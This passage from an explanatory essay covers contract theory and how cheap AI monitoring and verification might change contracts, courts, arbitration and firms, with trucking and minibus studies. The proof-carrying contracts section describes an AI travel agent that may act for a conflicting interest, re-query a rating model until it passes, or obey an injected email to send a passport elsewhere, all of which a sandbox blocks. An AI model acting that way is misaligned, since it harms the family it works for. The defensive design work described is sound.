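Suppose a contract recognises two neighbouring levels, and the parties consider adding one halfway between them. The new level lets contractors whose ideal lies in the gap get closer to that ideal. If the gap were half as wide, half as many contractors would benefit and each would gain a quarter as much, so the total benefit would be an eighth as large. Economists call a benefit that shrinks with the cube of the gap *third-order*.

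To add the level, the parties also have to distinguish everything in the lower half of the gap from everything in the upper half. In a gap half as wide, there are a quarter as many pairs to distinguish. The cost shrinks with the square of the gap, so it is *second-order*. In arbitrary units, the comparison might look like this:

| Width of the gap | Benefit of a level in the middle | Front-end cost |
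|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Splitting the wide gaps is well worth the cost, but splitting a gap of width 2 only breaks even, and splitting a narrower one loses money. Cheaper drafting lowers the break-even width but never eliminates it. If the front-end costs in the table were halved, the break-even width would be 1.

Back-end costs work differently. The buyer has to be able to distinguish the level of effort a contractor delivers from every lower level the contractor might have been tempted to choose. The cost of this doesn't depend on how many levels the contract recognises, but it is greater for higher levels because there are more ways to fall short of them. Proof therefore acts like an extra cost of production. When it is expensive, the buyer asks for less effort but has no reason to limit the contract to fewer levels.

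In the procurement application, the best number of levels is within one of

1 + β² / (12 α κ),

where κ is the front-end cost of each distinction, β is how quickly the burden of effort rises, and α is how strongly a contractor's productivity affects his costs. If α and β are both 1 and κ is 1/32, the best contract has four levels: no effort, one third, two thirds and full effort. Halving κ raises the number to six, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 28. The back-end cost does not appear in the formula. Neither does the value of the contractor's output, which may help to explain why billion-dollar contracts can be as vague as small ones.

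#### What this implies for AI

Corrao and colleagues cite the car-hire firm Europcar, whose British terms set out what customers owe for a dent in the front bumper of a small car. A dent under 2 cm costs nothing, one of 2 to 5 cm costs £542, one of 5 to 15 cm costs £694, and anything larger costs £738. Suppose an AI scanner could measure every dent to the millimetre for free. Customers and the company would argue less about whether a dent was 4.9 or 5.1 cm, but the model predicts that the company would keep its four bands. It would add more only if it became easier to work out what a 7 cm dent should cost and to write that down in terms that customers and courts can apply.

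Corrao and colleagues would argue that even a short formula that covers every case, such as £60 per centimetre, can be expensive to write because the parties must establish the distinctions it draws. They point to a survey by the economist Truman Bewley, in which employers who avoided piece rates often complained of the cost of setting them. This explanation is plausible, but the survey is only consistent with the theory and doesn't test it. A good test would compare contracts before and after drafting became cheaper. Parties may also leave terms vague for strategic reasons unrelated to drafting costs.

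Cheaper proof alone doesn't necessarily make contracts more complete, but it can determine whether there is a contract at all. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers a customer who pays an agent a share of the proceeds, while the agent privately chooses which language model to use. If the customer has to pay a fixed amount to verify quality in every round, the best share stays the same, but the verification cost may make the arrangement not worth having. Similarly, the AI signal in the bonus example made a new job possible without making its terms more detailed.

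A monitor also has front-end costs. Before it can report on a carer's patience, somebody has to decide what counts as impatience, collect examples and test the model on them. A cheaper camera doesn't reduce these costs. A language model might reduce them a great deal if it could apply an ordinary description of patience without special training, or if it helped the family write the description.

Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, applies the theory to AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. Language models can already draft contracts at negligible extra cost, and they can write clauses for unusual cases that no human drafter would think of. If the theory is right, this should make contracts more complete. Rinehart nevertheless has several doubts:

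- There may be computational limits to specifying every contingency. This would rule out a perfect contract, though it wouldn't stop contracts from becoming much more detailed than they are now.
- Logs, model weights and an AI system's explanations of its own behaviour may not meet legal standards of proof. This doubt is more serious, because an extra clause is useless if nobody can prove a breach of it.
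- Many AI systems behave probabilistically, which blurs the line between an intentional breach and an accidental one.
- Every US state prohibits people who aren't lawyers from drafting legal documents for others. Rinehart thinks that courts would probably throw out a contract that two AI agents had negotiated, and notes that courts have ruled against the online service LegalZoom for answering specific questions about contract terms. The rule should matter less to a firm whose own lawyers use AI to draft.

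Drafting software also doesn't remove the work of negotiating. An AI model can list two hundred things that might go wrong with a shipment, but the buyer and seller still have to agree on who pays for each one.

### Checking only some of the time

Even expensive evidence can support a contract if the parties seldom have to collect it. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed a case in which only the borrower knows how much money there is to share, and the lender can find out only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment has to be a fixed sum, because the borrower would otherwise report whatever made it smallest. Townsend showed that the best contract sets a fixed payment and calls for an audit only when the borrower's results are poor, much as an ordinary loan does.

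Suppose a baker has an 80 percent chance of a good year, in which she earns 100, and otherwise earns 20. Her lender needs to get back 50 on average, and an audit costs her 5. If she reports a good year, she pays the lender 58.75 and there is no audit. If she reports a bad year, an auditor checks her books, and the lender takes the remaining 15. She gains nothing by lying in a good year, since the audit would expose her and she would have to pay for it on top of the 58.75. The threat of an audit is enough to keep her honest, so she expects to spend 1 a year on audits instead of the 5 she would spend if she were audited every year.

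If AI made audits almost free, the parties could check every year and let the payment vary with the bakery's profits. Townsend notes that outside shareholders have to verify a firm's profits, so shares need more checking than debt. Cheaper audits might therefore let some small businesses that can only borrow today raise money by selling a share of their profits.

Townsend also found that checking at random can be better than checking every time results are poor. In the earlier example of the worker with no savings, suppose an expert can establish for certain whether she made an effort, at a cost of 20. If the employer checks every time and pays her 10 for working, the total cost is 30. If the employer instead checks one time in ten and pays her 100 whenever a check shows that she worked, her expected pay is still 10, but checking costs only 2 on average, so the total falls to 12. Checking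 one time in a thousand and promising 10,000 lowers the total to 10.02.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, prove that there is no best version of such a scheme, because the employer can always save money by checking less often and promising more pay after a check. They regard this strategy as unrealistic, since an employer may not be able to commit to a particular chance of checking, and close inspection usually uncovers reasons to pay less rather than more. They show that a best contract does exist if either the commitment or the extra pay is ruled out.

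Take the rule that a check can never raise her pay. The employer pays s unless a check shows that the worker shirked, and checks with probability q. Shirking then costs her qs on average, so s has to be at least 10/q. The employer's total cost is

10/q + 20q,

which is lowest when she checks about 71 percent of the time. That comes to 28.3, which is not much better than the 30 it costs to check every time. If a check costs 40, the employer should check half the time and pay 20, which gives the worker a rent of 10. If a check costs 10 or less, the employer should check every time, and the worker has no rent. Cheap monitors may therefore lead employers to watch everything, even where occasional checks used to be enough.

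#### Using a cheap signal to decide

Saig and colleagues focus mainly on customers who buy text or code from an AI provider and can't see whether it used the expensive model they are paying for. Under their *adaptive contract*, the customer starts with a cheap signal and uses the result to decide whether to pay for a better one. In an earlier version of the work, *Clause for Concern* by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, the customer first checks whether the code compiles, which costs almost nothing, and may then hire a programmer to read it.

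They show that when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model, the best contract can pay for just one combination of results. Suppose the old signal in the bonus example is free and the AI signal costs 2 each time. Using the AI signal alone costs 12.6, including pay. If the employer runs it only after the old signal reads "good", and pays the bonus only when both do, the cost falls to 11.7. She has no reason to investigate a "bad" reading, because she won't pay the bonus in that case anyway. Townsend's lender also checks when the other party is asking for money, but that happens after bad news, when the baker asks to pay less.

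#### When to inspect

The timing of inspections matters as well as their number. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi) reports that American nursing homes usually get no warning of an inspection, but inspectors often come on a predictable schedule. The homes slacken just after an inspection and increase their effort as the next one approaches, and patients' survival falls and rises in the same pattern. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field study of market vendors in which inspectors varied how often and how predictably they visited. Vendors hid violations about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement, because they learned the most about the schedule from those visits.

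Whether inspections should be random or predictable depends on the work. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle study an employer who fires an agent if an inspection detects shirking. Predictable inspections are best when the agent's work mainly produces breakthroughs, as in research, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. Care work mostly prevents breakdowns, so a carer's employer should inspect at random. Continuous recording could make this easier, because an inspector could choose which hours to review afterwards, and the carer couldn't safely shirk just after an inspection.

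## Will courts and arbitrators act on what an AI finds?

Suppose the elderly man's monitor works well. Over a month of mornings, it classifies the carer as impatient on eleven. The man withholds her pay, and she sues. The finding makes her promise to be patient enforceable only if a judge or arbitrator will act on it. A judge might refuse to admit it as evidence, or might require an expert to explain it, and the expert's fee could exceed the pay in dispute.

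There are four ways to turn a finding into a payment, and they differ in what the losing side can still contest:

| Route | Who decides | What the loser can contest |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | A judge or jury | The record, the finding and the meaning of the promise |
| Binding clause | The monitor both sides agreed on | Whether the clause is valid and the monitor ran as agreed |
| AI arbitration | An AI model, so far with a human arbitrator | Everything during the case, very little afterwards |
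| Automatic execution | A program | Usually nothing until the money has moved |

### Evidence in court

In US federal courts, the test an AI's finding must pass depends largely on how a party presents it. If an expert witness relies on a model, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies. The judge must find that the testimony would help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods in a reliable way. The man's family might instead call the technician who installed the monitor to read out its result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, thinks Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover a witness who merely "pressed the button". The law professor Andrea Roth told the committee that the current rules already allow AI evidence without a human expert, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

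The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by holding AI output to the same tests as an expert's opinion. In May 2025, the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

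In May 2026, the committee rewrote the draft but decided not to put it forward. Under the new version, a party offering AI output would have to give notice and ordinarily have an expert explain how the system produced it. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version of the rule more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

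Even if Rule 707 never takes effect, the committee's draft notes are a good guide to how the carer's lawyer could attack the finding. The lawyer could ask:

- whether the developer trained the model on people like her
- whether anyone tested it in conditions like those in the man's home, and not just on recordings from a call centre
- which recordings the system deleted, and whether running it again gives the same result
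- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether her own expert can get access to it
- whether she knows as much about how it works as she would be entitled to know about a human expert's reasoning

If nobody can explain how the model reached its result, the notes advise judges to exclude the result in most cases, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Even then, her lawyer should ask how common impatience is, because when breaches are rare, half of the flags can be wrong even if the error rate is low. The lawyer can't cross-examine the model, so the notes suggest that judges consider warning jurors not to trust a result just because a machine produced it.

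A dispute over a month's pay isn't worth that much litigation. The family would often do better to use the model as a search tool. It picks out the eleven incidents, the family plays the recordings, and the judge decides whether they show impatience. Nobody has to defend the model's assessment, because it isn't offered as evidence. Queensland uses its phone-detection system similarly when people check the photographs it flags. A search tool works less well for a finding that no single recording shows, such as a supplier running its machines slightly too hot over ten thousand hours.

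Recordings can also be fake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports warnings from OpenAI and Meta about deepfakes in US courts, but only 15 of the 931 judges in a survey had handled a dispute over one. A party now needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a recording is genuine. The committee is keeping a stricter draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve. Under it, the carer would first have to produce evidence that someone used AI to fabricate the recording. The family would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine, which would be easier if the camera signed its files.

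If the carer said only that the recording could be a deepfake, her objection would fail. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage was a deepfake.

### Agreeing to accept the finding

The parties can avoid most of these arguments by agreeing in advance that the monitor's finding settles the matter. Parties to commercial contracts already do this with human experts, as when the buyer and seller of a business agree to accept an independent accountant's valuation. With such an agreement, the court only has to decide whether the agreed monitor, run in the agreed way, reported that the carer was impatient, which is much easier to prove than whether she was.

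*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a trip. The hotels have to be good enough, but no formula can settle whether a hotel suits a family. So when the two sides sign, they choose an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels out of 10 from photos and reviews, and the model's rating counts as the truth under the contract.

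The system also records each rating, so asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence returns the same number. Without this record, an agent could keep asking until it got the rating it wanted, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a mediocre hotel needs a 7 to pass and has a 30 percent chance of getting one on each try. With five tries, the agent would have an 83 percent chance of at least one passing score. Keeping the first answer removes this advantage, but that answer may still be wrong. The parties should also agree on which photos the model is given, or the agent might get another try by sending better ones.

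A binding clause suits firms that can work out what the monitor's mistakes will cost them and adjust the price. A carer who signed one might lose the chance to explain that the man had just thrown a cup at her. Courts in many countries can also refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers or employees, so such a clause may be least reliable in the household agreements where going to court is too expensive.

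### Arbitration by AI

In arbitration, the parties choose a private adjudicator and agree to accept the decision, called an award. Courts usually enforce awards without reconsidering who was right. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation, began offering an AI arbitrator. It takes only two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The AAA trained it on past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

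The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The system summarises their submissions, and the parties check that it has understood them.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

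As Mayer Brown (2025) points out, the documents-only limit excludes any case that depends on a witness's credibility. That would include the carer's dispute unless the recordings settled it.

By March 2026, the AI arbitrator had not issued its first award, partly because both sides have to consent, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA claims that the system saves at least 20 to 25 percent of the time and 35 to 45 percent of the cost of an ordinary documents-only case. A question-and-answer page from ACR-GNY, a New York association for conflict resolution, attributes similar figures to "early testing". These figures don't show whether the system's drafts were right. Learning from past awards may make decisions more consistent, as Quinn Emanuel suggests, but the system could also learn past arbitrators' biases, such as any tendency to favour main contractors over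 subcontractors.

Savings of this size may not make many new promises enforceable. Suppose a customer owes a tiler $1,000, the tiler has a 70 percent chance of proving it, and each side pays its own costs. The claim is worth $700 on average, so the tiler won't start an arbitration that costs $1,500. A 40 percent saving lowers the cost to $900, which is still more than $700. If arbitration cost $50, the tiler would go ahead, and a customer who knew this would be more likely to pay without a dispute.

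Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes a design meant to make arbitration cheap enough for deals like this. An AI adjudicator would read the contract and ask the parties to confirm its interpretation. If a dispute arose, it would collect documents and logs, interview both sides, consider how people with different viewpoints would judge the case, and explain its decision. Software could then release money from *escrow*, where a third party holds it until the parties meet agreed conditions. A party who disagreed with the decision could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and could go to court as a last resort.

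Forethought, a research organisation, thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but it describes several obstacles. The models may not have good enough judgement for high-stakes cases, and they are not yet as fair and neutral as the full design requires. Even if they were, people would need a lot of confidence in them before risking much money. Courts would have to recognise the decisions, or the contract would have to enforce itself. Current systems also can't handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world.

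Conflicting evidence is the biggest obstacle in the carer's case. An AI arbitrator with only her account and the man's would have no better reason than a judge to believe either of them, however little it charged. Cheap arbitration makes a good monitor more valuable, because people can afford to use its evidence in smaller disputes. Forethought suggests starting with purely digital disputes and running an AI system alongside ordinary arbitration to see whether it reaches the same conclusions. This trial could show whether the system favours one kind of party more than human arbitrators do. It would be less useful for determining who was right when human arbitrators disagree with each other.

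### Letting software enforce the promise

Software can also enforce an agreement without an adjudicator, as when a lender remotely locks a phone after a missed payment. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that moves digital assets when certain conditions are met. Smart contracts still lead to disputes, and the American Arbitration Association launched a panel for them in July 2026 (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*, 2026).

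Ciliberto and colleagues designed proof-carrying contracts for AI agents that might make mistakes, serve someone else's interests or fall for a malicious email. In their travel example, the agency's agent can commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee and controls every tool the agent can use. To use a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's terms will hold throughout the operation, whatever happens. The Airlock checks the proof and performs the operation only if it is valid.

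If the agent has already committed *s* euros and wants to book a hotel for at most *m* euros, it has to prove that

s + m ≤ 2,000 and the hotel's rating ≥ 7.

After booking a hotel for €900, the agent could book another for up to €1,100. In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the booking doesn't go through. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, and asking again returns the same rating. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognise the email as a trick.

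Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious. If the agent proves it has finished the job, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the money. This avoids the problem of a party who breaks a promise and can't pay damages, because the agency's agent can't overspend and the family can't withhold a fee the agency has earned.

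However, the Airlock can't guarantee that a report about the outside world is true. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and here the assumptions include the tools' descriptions of the world. To collect the fee, the agent proves that the records show a hotel booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa. If the visa record came from a forged letter, the proof would still be valid and the agency would still be paid. A more careful proof wouldn't help, because the error is in the record. Similarly, a hotel's rating might be based on photos taken before its roof began to leak.

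Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording each remaining assumption and who agrees to take responsibility for it. If an assumption proved false, the family would know whom to pursue, but they might still have to go to court.

Proof-carrying contracts therefore work best for promises about actions inside software, such as staying within a budget or keeping a file private. They could release a carer's pay when a monitor reports that she was patient, but they would not make the report more accurate. Someone also has to write the terms in a formal language, which adds to the front-end costs. Ciliberto and colleagues hope to reduce those costs with reusable modules for common tasks such as payments, but the software will still enforce a badly written term as written.

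### Who checks the AI?

The AAA relies on a human arbitrator to catch the AI's mistakes, but a Québec case that did not involve the AAA's system shows how human oversight can fail. An arbitrator used AI to help with an award in a dispute involving the public health agency Santé Québec, and relied on legal authorities that did not exist and that the AI had apparently invented. The Superior Court of Québec set the award aside in April 2026, apparently the first time a state court had done so with an AI-drafted award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power". The use of AI was not in itself the issue, according to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*.

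The invented authorities exposed the arbitrator's reliance on AI. If the system had cited real cases but misread the evidence, the parties might never have found out. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such obvious errors. A reviewer's promise to check an AI's work is hard to verify, so it also creates moral hazard.

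Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that this problem gets worse as AI becomes more reliable (Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). When mistakes are rare, a reviewer who approves everything is nearly always right, so it is expensive to pay reviewers enough to make careful checking worth their effort.

Suppose an arbitration body pays a reviewer a bonus whenever an award turns out to be sound, but can't fine the reviewer when it doesn't. Checking a draft award takes $10 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches every mistake. A mistake that gets through costs the arbitration body $50,000. The formula from the earlier bonus examples gives the smallest bonus that will get the reviewer to check.

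| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus needed for checking | $100 | $1,000 |
| Average loss without checking | $5,000 | $500 |
| Cheaper option | Check, at $100 | Don't check, at $500 |

With the better AI, the arbitration body stops paying for checks and its average cost rises from $100 to $500, so it would be better off with the worse AI. Checking would still benefit the body and the reviewer taken together, because $10 of effort would prevent an average loss of $500, but the body would have to pay the reviewer $1,000 to make that effort. Bastani and Cachon conclude that organisations may reasonably delay adopting better AI, use it without human checks, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

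In this example, the arbitration body could solve the problem by planting mistakes. If it put one in every tenth draft and paid the reviewer $100 for finding it, careful checking would earn an average of $10 a draft, just enough to cover the effort. A reviewer who approved everything would earn nothing. This works only if the planted mistakes look like real ones. The arbitration body would also have to remove any that the reviewer missed.

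Wharton recommends using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know which parts of its work to check. If an AI arbitrator always added up invoices correctly but often misjudged who had caused a delay, the human arbitrator could skip the arithmetic and concentrate on the delay.

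## How does verifiable work change firms?

Ownership often substitutes for proof of how people work, so better proof should change who owns things. American trucking is the best test of this, because monitors spread through the industry between two national surveys. *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) uses those surveys to study why some drivers own their trucks while others drive company trucks. The monitors were simple recorders without AI, but they let companies check conduct that had been almost impossible to prove.

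### Who should own the truck?

A truck lasts longest if it travels at a steady, moderate speed, but many drivers would rather go fast and use the time they save for a longer break or a visit to friends. Before trucks had recorders, a company knew whether its truck had arrived on time but very little about how it had been driven. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear themselves, so they have a good reason to slow down. The temptation to speed is greatest on long hauls, where speeding can save more time.

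Driver ownership creates the hold-up problem on return trips. A company's dispatcher tries to find each truck a return load, usually while it is already on the road, so the contract can't list these loads in advance. The dispatcher can assign a load to a company-owned truck, but a driver who owns the truck can refuse it, a custom the trade calls "no forced dispatch". A company driver who quits far from base has to find another way home, whereas an owner can drive away in the truck. Owners may therefore spend time looking for other loads to strengthen their bargaining position, and a dispatcher may not bother to arrange a profitable but urgent pickup that the driver could refuse.

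Giving the company control of a truck that the driver owns wouldn't solve this, because the company could send it on jobs that ruin the engine at the driver's expense.

Suppose that the yearly costs for each truck are as follows, and that a recorder costing $500 a year would stop careless driving entirely:

| Type of haul | Careless driving, if the company owns | Bargaining, if the driver owns | Best owner without recorder | Best owner with recorder |
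|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with return loads | $3,000 | $2,000 | Driver | Company |
| Long, without return loads | $3,000 | $200 | Driver | Driver |
| Medium, with return loads | $1,000 | $2,000 | Company | Company |

The recorder changes who should own the truck only on long hauls with return loads. Without return loads, there is little to bargain over, so the driver may as well keep the truck. On medium hauls, the company already owns the truck, and the recorder only improves the driving. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that driver ownership would fall as recorders spread, with the largest drop on long hauls.

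### What the surveys showed

The US Census Bureau's surveys covered 19,308 of the relevant trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Hardly any had an on-board computer in 1987, but about 19 percent did by 1992. The cheaper kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and braking for the company to read when the driver got back. The other kind, which cost $3,000 to $4,000, could also show where the truck was and let the dispatcher message the driver.

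Over the same five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell by about 30 percent:

| Usual distance from base | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% |

Driver ownership fell most, in percentage points, on long hauls, where companies had also installed the most computers. Because two trends can coincide without one causing the other, Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as trucks based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers. When the share of trucks with computers rose from zero to 20 percent, the share driven by their owners fell by about 8 percent overall and 15 percent on long hauls. The link was also stronger where return loads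 were common, as the bargaining explanation predicts.

A company that was going to buy out its drivers anyway might have installed computers afterwards. Baker and Hubbard therefore used differences in cargo. Firms that carry petroleum or chemicals have other reasons to want a recorder, such as satisfying their insurers, that shouldn't affect who owns the truck. By this method, computers explain about half of the fall in driver ownership, compared with just over a quarter by the simpler method. It assumes that without computers, ownership would have changed at the same rate whatever the cargo.

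The estimates also depend on how one treats groups that had no owner-drivers to begin with. Nearly half of the groups had none in either survey, and a simple regression that includes them finds almost no effect. Baker and Hubbard reply that a share of zero can't fall, so including these groups would hide a real effect. This seems right, but it means most of the evidence comes from parts of the industry where both kinds of driver were common.

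Fuel use gives a rough check on whether people drove differently. On long hauls, company trucks with trip recorders got 0.29 miles per gallon more than company trucks without computers. For trucks driven by their owners, the difference was 0.13. Recorders also help mechanics maintain the engine, but that should benefit both kinds of truck about equally. The 0.16 gap between these gains is therefore an estimate of how much monitoring improved the driving. It would save about $620 a year on a truck that covers 100,000 miles with fuel at $1 a gallon, which is more than the recorder cost.

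This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ownership. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, partly because so few owner-drivers had recorders, and it doesn't appear for the more expensive computers. Among long-haul trucks without computers, company drivers used no more fuel than owner-drivers, although in theory they should have driven worse. Companies may have put computers in the trucks of the drivers they trusted least, so that the company drivers without them were mostly careful ones.

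### Why better information can also break firms up

*Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examines whether a company with goods to move uses its own fleet or hires a trucking firm. It finds that the same computers that made firms larger in the other trucking study could also make them smaller.

A company's own drivers often have other tasks, such as unloading the goods, sorting them and putting them in the customer's storeroom. This makes them harder to manage, because a driver can unload slowly and then speed to the next stop to make up the time. A trip recorder logs the time at each stop and the speed in between, so it makes these mixed jobs easier to supervise and gives the company more reason to keep its own fleet.

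Knowing where every truck is at each moment instead helps dispatchers find the next load. This benefits trucking firms more, because they search for loads on behalf of many customers and keep more of the profit from a good match.

Baker and Hubbard followed groups of trucks through 1987, 1992 and 1997. In groups where the share of trucks with trip recorders rose by 20 percentage points more than elsewhere, the share in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. Replacing the recorders with location systems on 20 percent of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 points towards hired firms. Location systems also do everything a trip recorder does, so fitting them to trucks that had no computer has both effects, which partly cancel out. On these estimates, fitting them to 20 percent of all trucks in this way would move only about 1 percent of all trucks to hired firms.

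The national figures fit this account. Companies' own fleets gained share up to 1992, while trip recorders were spreading. They lost some of that share by 1997, and nearly all of the growth in computers after 1992 was in location systems. Many other things changed in those years, so the comparison between groups is better evidence than the national trend.

An AI system that both checks and coordinates work could move work into firms or out of them. A care agency that can verify that its carers are patient might prefer to employ them, but software that matches carers with families at short notice might help carers work for themselves.

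### What monitoring does inside a firm

Most monitors don't change who owns anything. The clearest evidence of how they affect an existing agreement comes from a randomized trial with privately owned minibuses in Nairobi. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) found that access to tracking data led owners to change the terms they set for their drivers, which cut costs and raised profits. The detailed figures that follow come from an earlier version, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021).

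Each morning, a minibus owner sets a target, and the driver keeps whatever the bus earns above it. If the bus earns less than the target, the owner expects the driver to hand over all the takings and may hire someone else the next day. Drivers are too poor to cover large losses, so the owner pays for repairs. A driver stuck in traffic can therefore take a shortcut along a potholed road, keep the extra fares and leave the owner to pay for a broken axle. The owner also risks a fine if the shortcut is off the bus's licensed route.

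The researchers put trackers in 255 minibuses, each belonging to an owner with only one bus. They gave half the owners an app that showed where the bus was, how long and how far it had travelled, and certain kinds of unsafe driving. All the drivers knew about the trackers. The app could not count passengers, so the owners still didn't know how much their drivers had collected.

After six months, the results were as follows:

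| Outcome | Effect of giving the owner the app |
|---|---|
| Daily target | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| Hours on the road | Up by about 1.5 hours a day, or 10% |
| Distance driven | Up by about 12 km a day, or 10% |
| Distance from the licensed route | About 400 metres less on average |
| Repair costs | Down by about $2 a day, or 46% |
| Fares collected | Almost no change |
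| Owner's profit | Up by about 12% in months four and five |

The buses also jolted less from side to side and up and down, which suggests the drivers were avoiding bad roads. The drivers were already working 14-hour days, so the extra time might have endangered passengers, but Kelley and colleagues report no significant increase in safety problems.

The owners kept the target system because the app still didn't show them how much drivers collected in fares. An owner who can't see the fares can't easily pay the driver a share of them, but she can still demand a fixed sum. If the tracker had also counted passengers, it might have changed the contract much more. If the target did fall, the reduction would have compensated drivers for working longer hours and giving up their shortcuts.

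No court was involved either. The app let the owner observe the driving, and her main sanction was to hire someone else the next morning. In a relational contract like this one, a monitor may be useful long before it is accurate enough to prove a breach in court.

#### Did the drivers gain?

Kelley and colleagues couldn't directly measure how drivers felt about the change, so they used a model of the agreement to estimate that a day's work had become 22 percent more burdensome. On this estimate, the job had been worth $442 more to the driver than the best alternative, and the app reduced that by $31. The owner gained $41. Only $10 of that was new value, and the rest came at the driver's expense, much as the employer in the earlier bonus example gained by cutting the worker's rent.

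Even that small total is uncertain. In the model, drivers would have gained if the burden had risen by less than 10 percent, and the two sides together would have lost if it had risen by more than 25 percent. Fitting the model to the data in a different way shows both sides gaining, but only if the work became less burdensome. Kelley and colleagues think that unlikely because the hours were so much longer. They sent drivers a survey six months later. Of the 60 percent who replied, 96 percent said they preferred driving with the tracker, though some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

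The owners' gain is also uncertain. The tracker cost $125, and the higher profits would add about $1,200 a year if they lasted. Yet owners said they would pay an average of about $45 for the system. Perhaps they doubted that the gains would last, or had little cash to spare.

By the end of the trial, the owners with the app had on average 0.145 more vehicles than the other owners, an increase of 11 percent. Kelley and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive in the published paper. If real, the effect would still be important, since owners stop at a single bus partly because a second driver is hard to watch.

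#### Public scores or cash?

In Nairobi, the information went to the owner, who could fire the driver. In *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety*, Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) tested what effect such information had without the owner's involvement. They used 50 minibuses in Addis Ababa between September and November 2025. Trackers recorded an alert whenever a driver braked sharply or went faster than 70 km an hour. One group of drivers started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 for every alert. In a second group, the researchers posted every driver's safety score each week in a chat that the whole group could read. They monitored a third group without offering bonuses or posting scores.

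The public scores seemed to reduce alerts by one or two a week, while the bonus had no clear effect. Drivers still valued a place in the bonus scheme more highly, which makes sense because the typical driver triggered only one alert a week before the scheme began and could collect 900 birr without changing anything. Adego and colleagues also think the bonus was too small relative to drivers' earnings.

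The pilot is too small to show that reputation works better than money. The researchers assigned fewer than 30 drivers at random, because they let some choose their group to measure how much they valued each scheme. Many drivers also refused to join a study that would track them, and those who agreed were probably safer than average. Still, public scores are cheap, and they could support promises between drivers who have no employer in common, if the drivers care what the others in the chat think of them.

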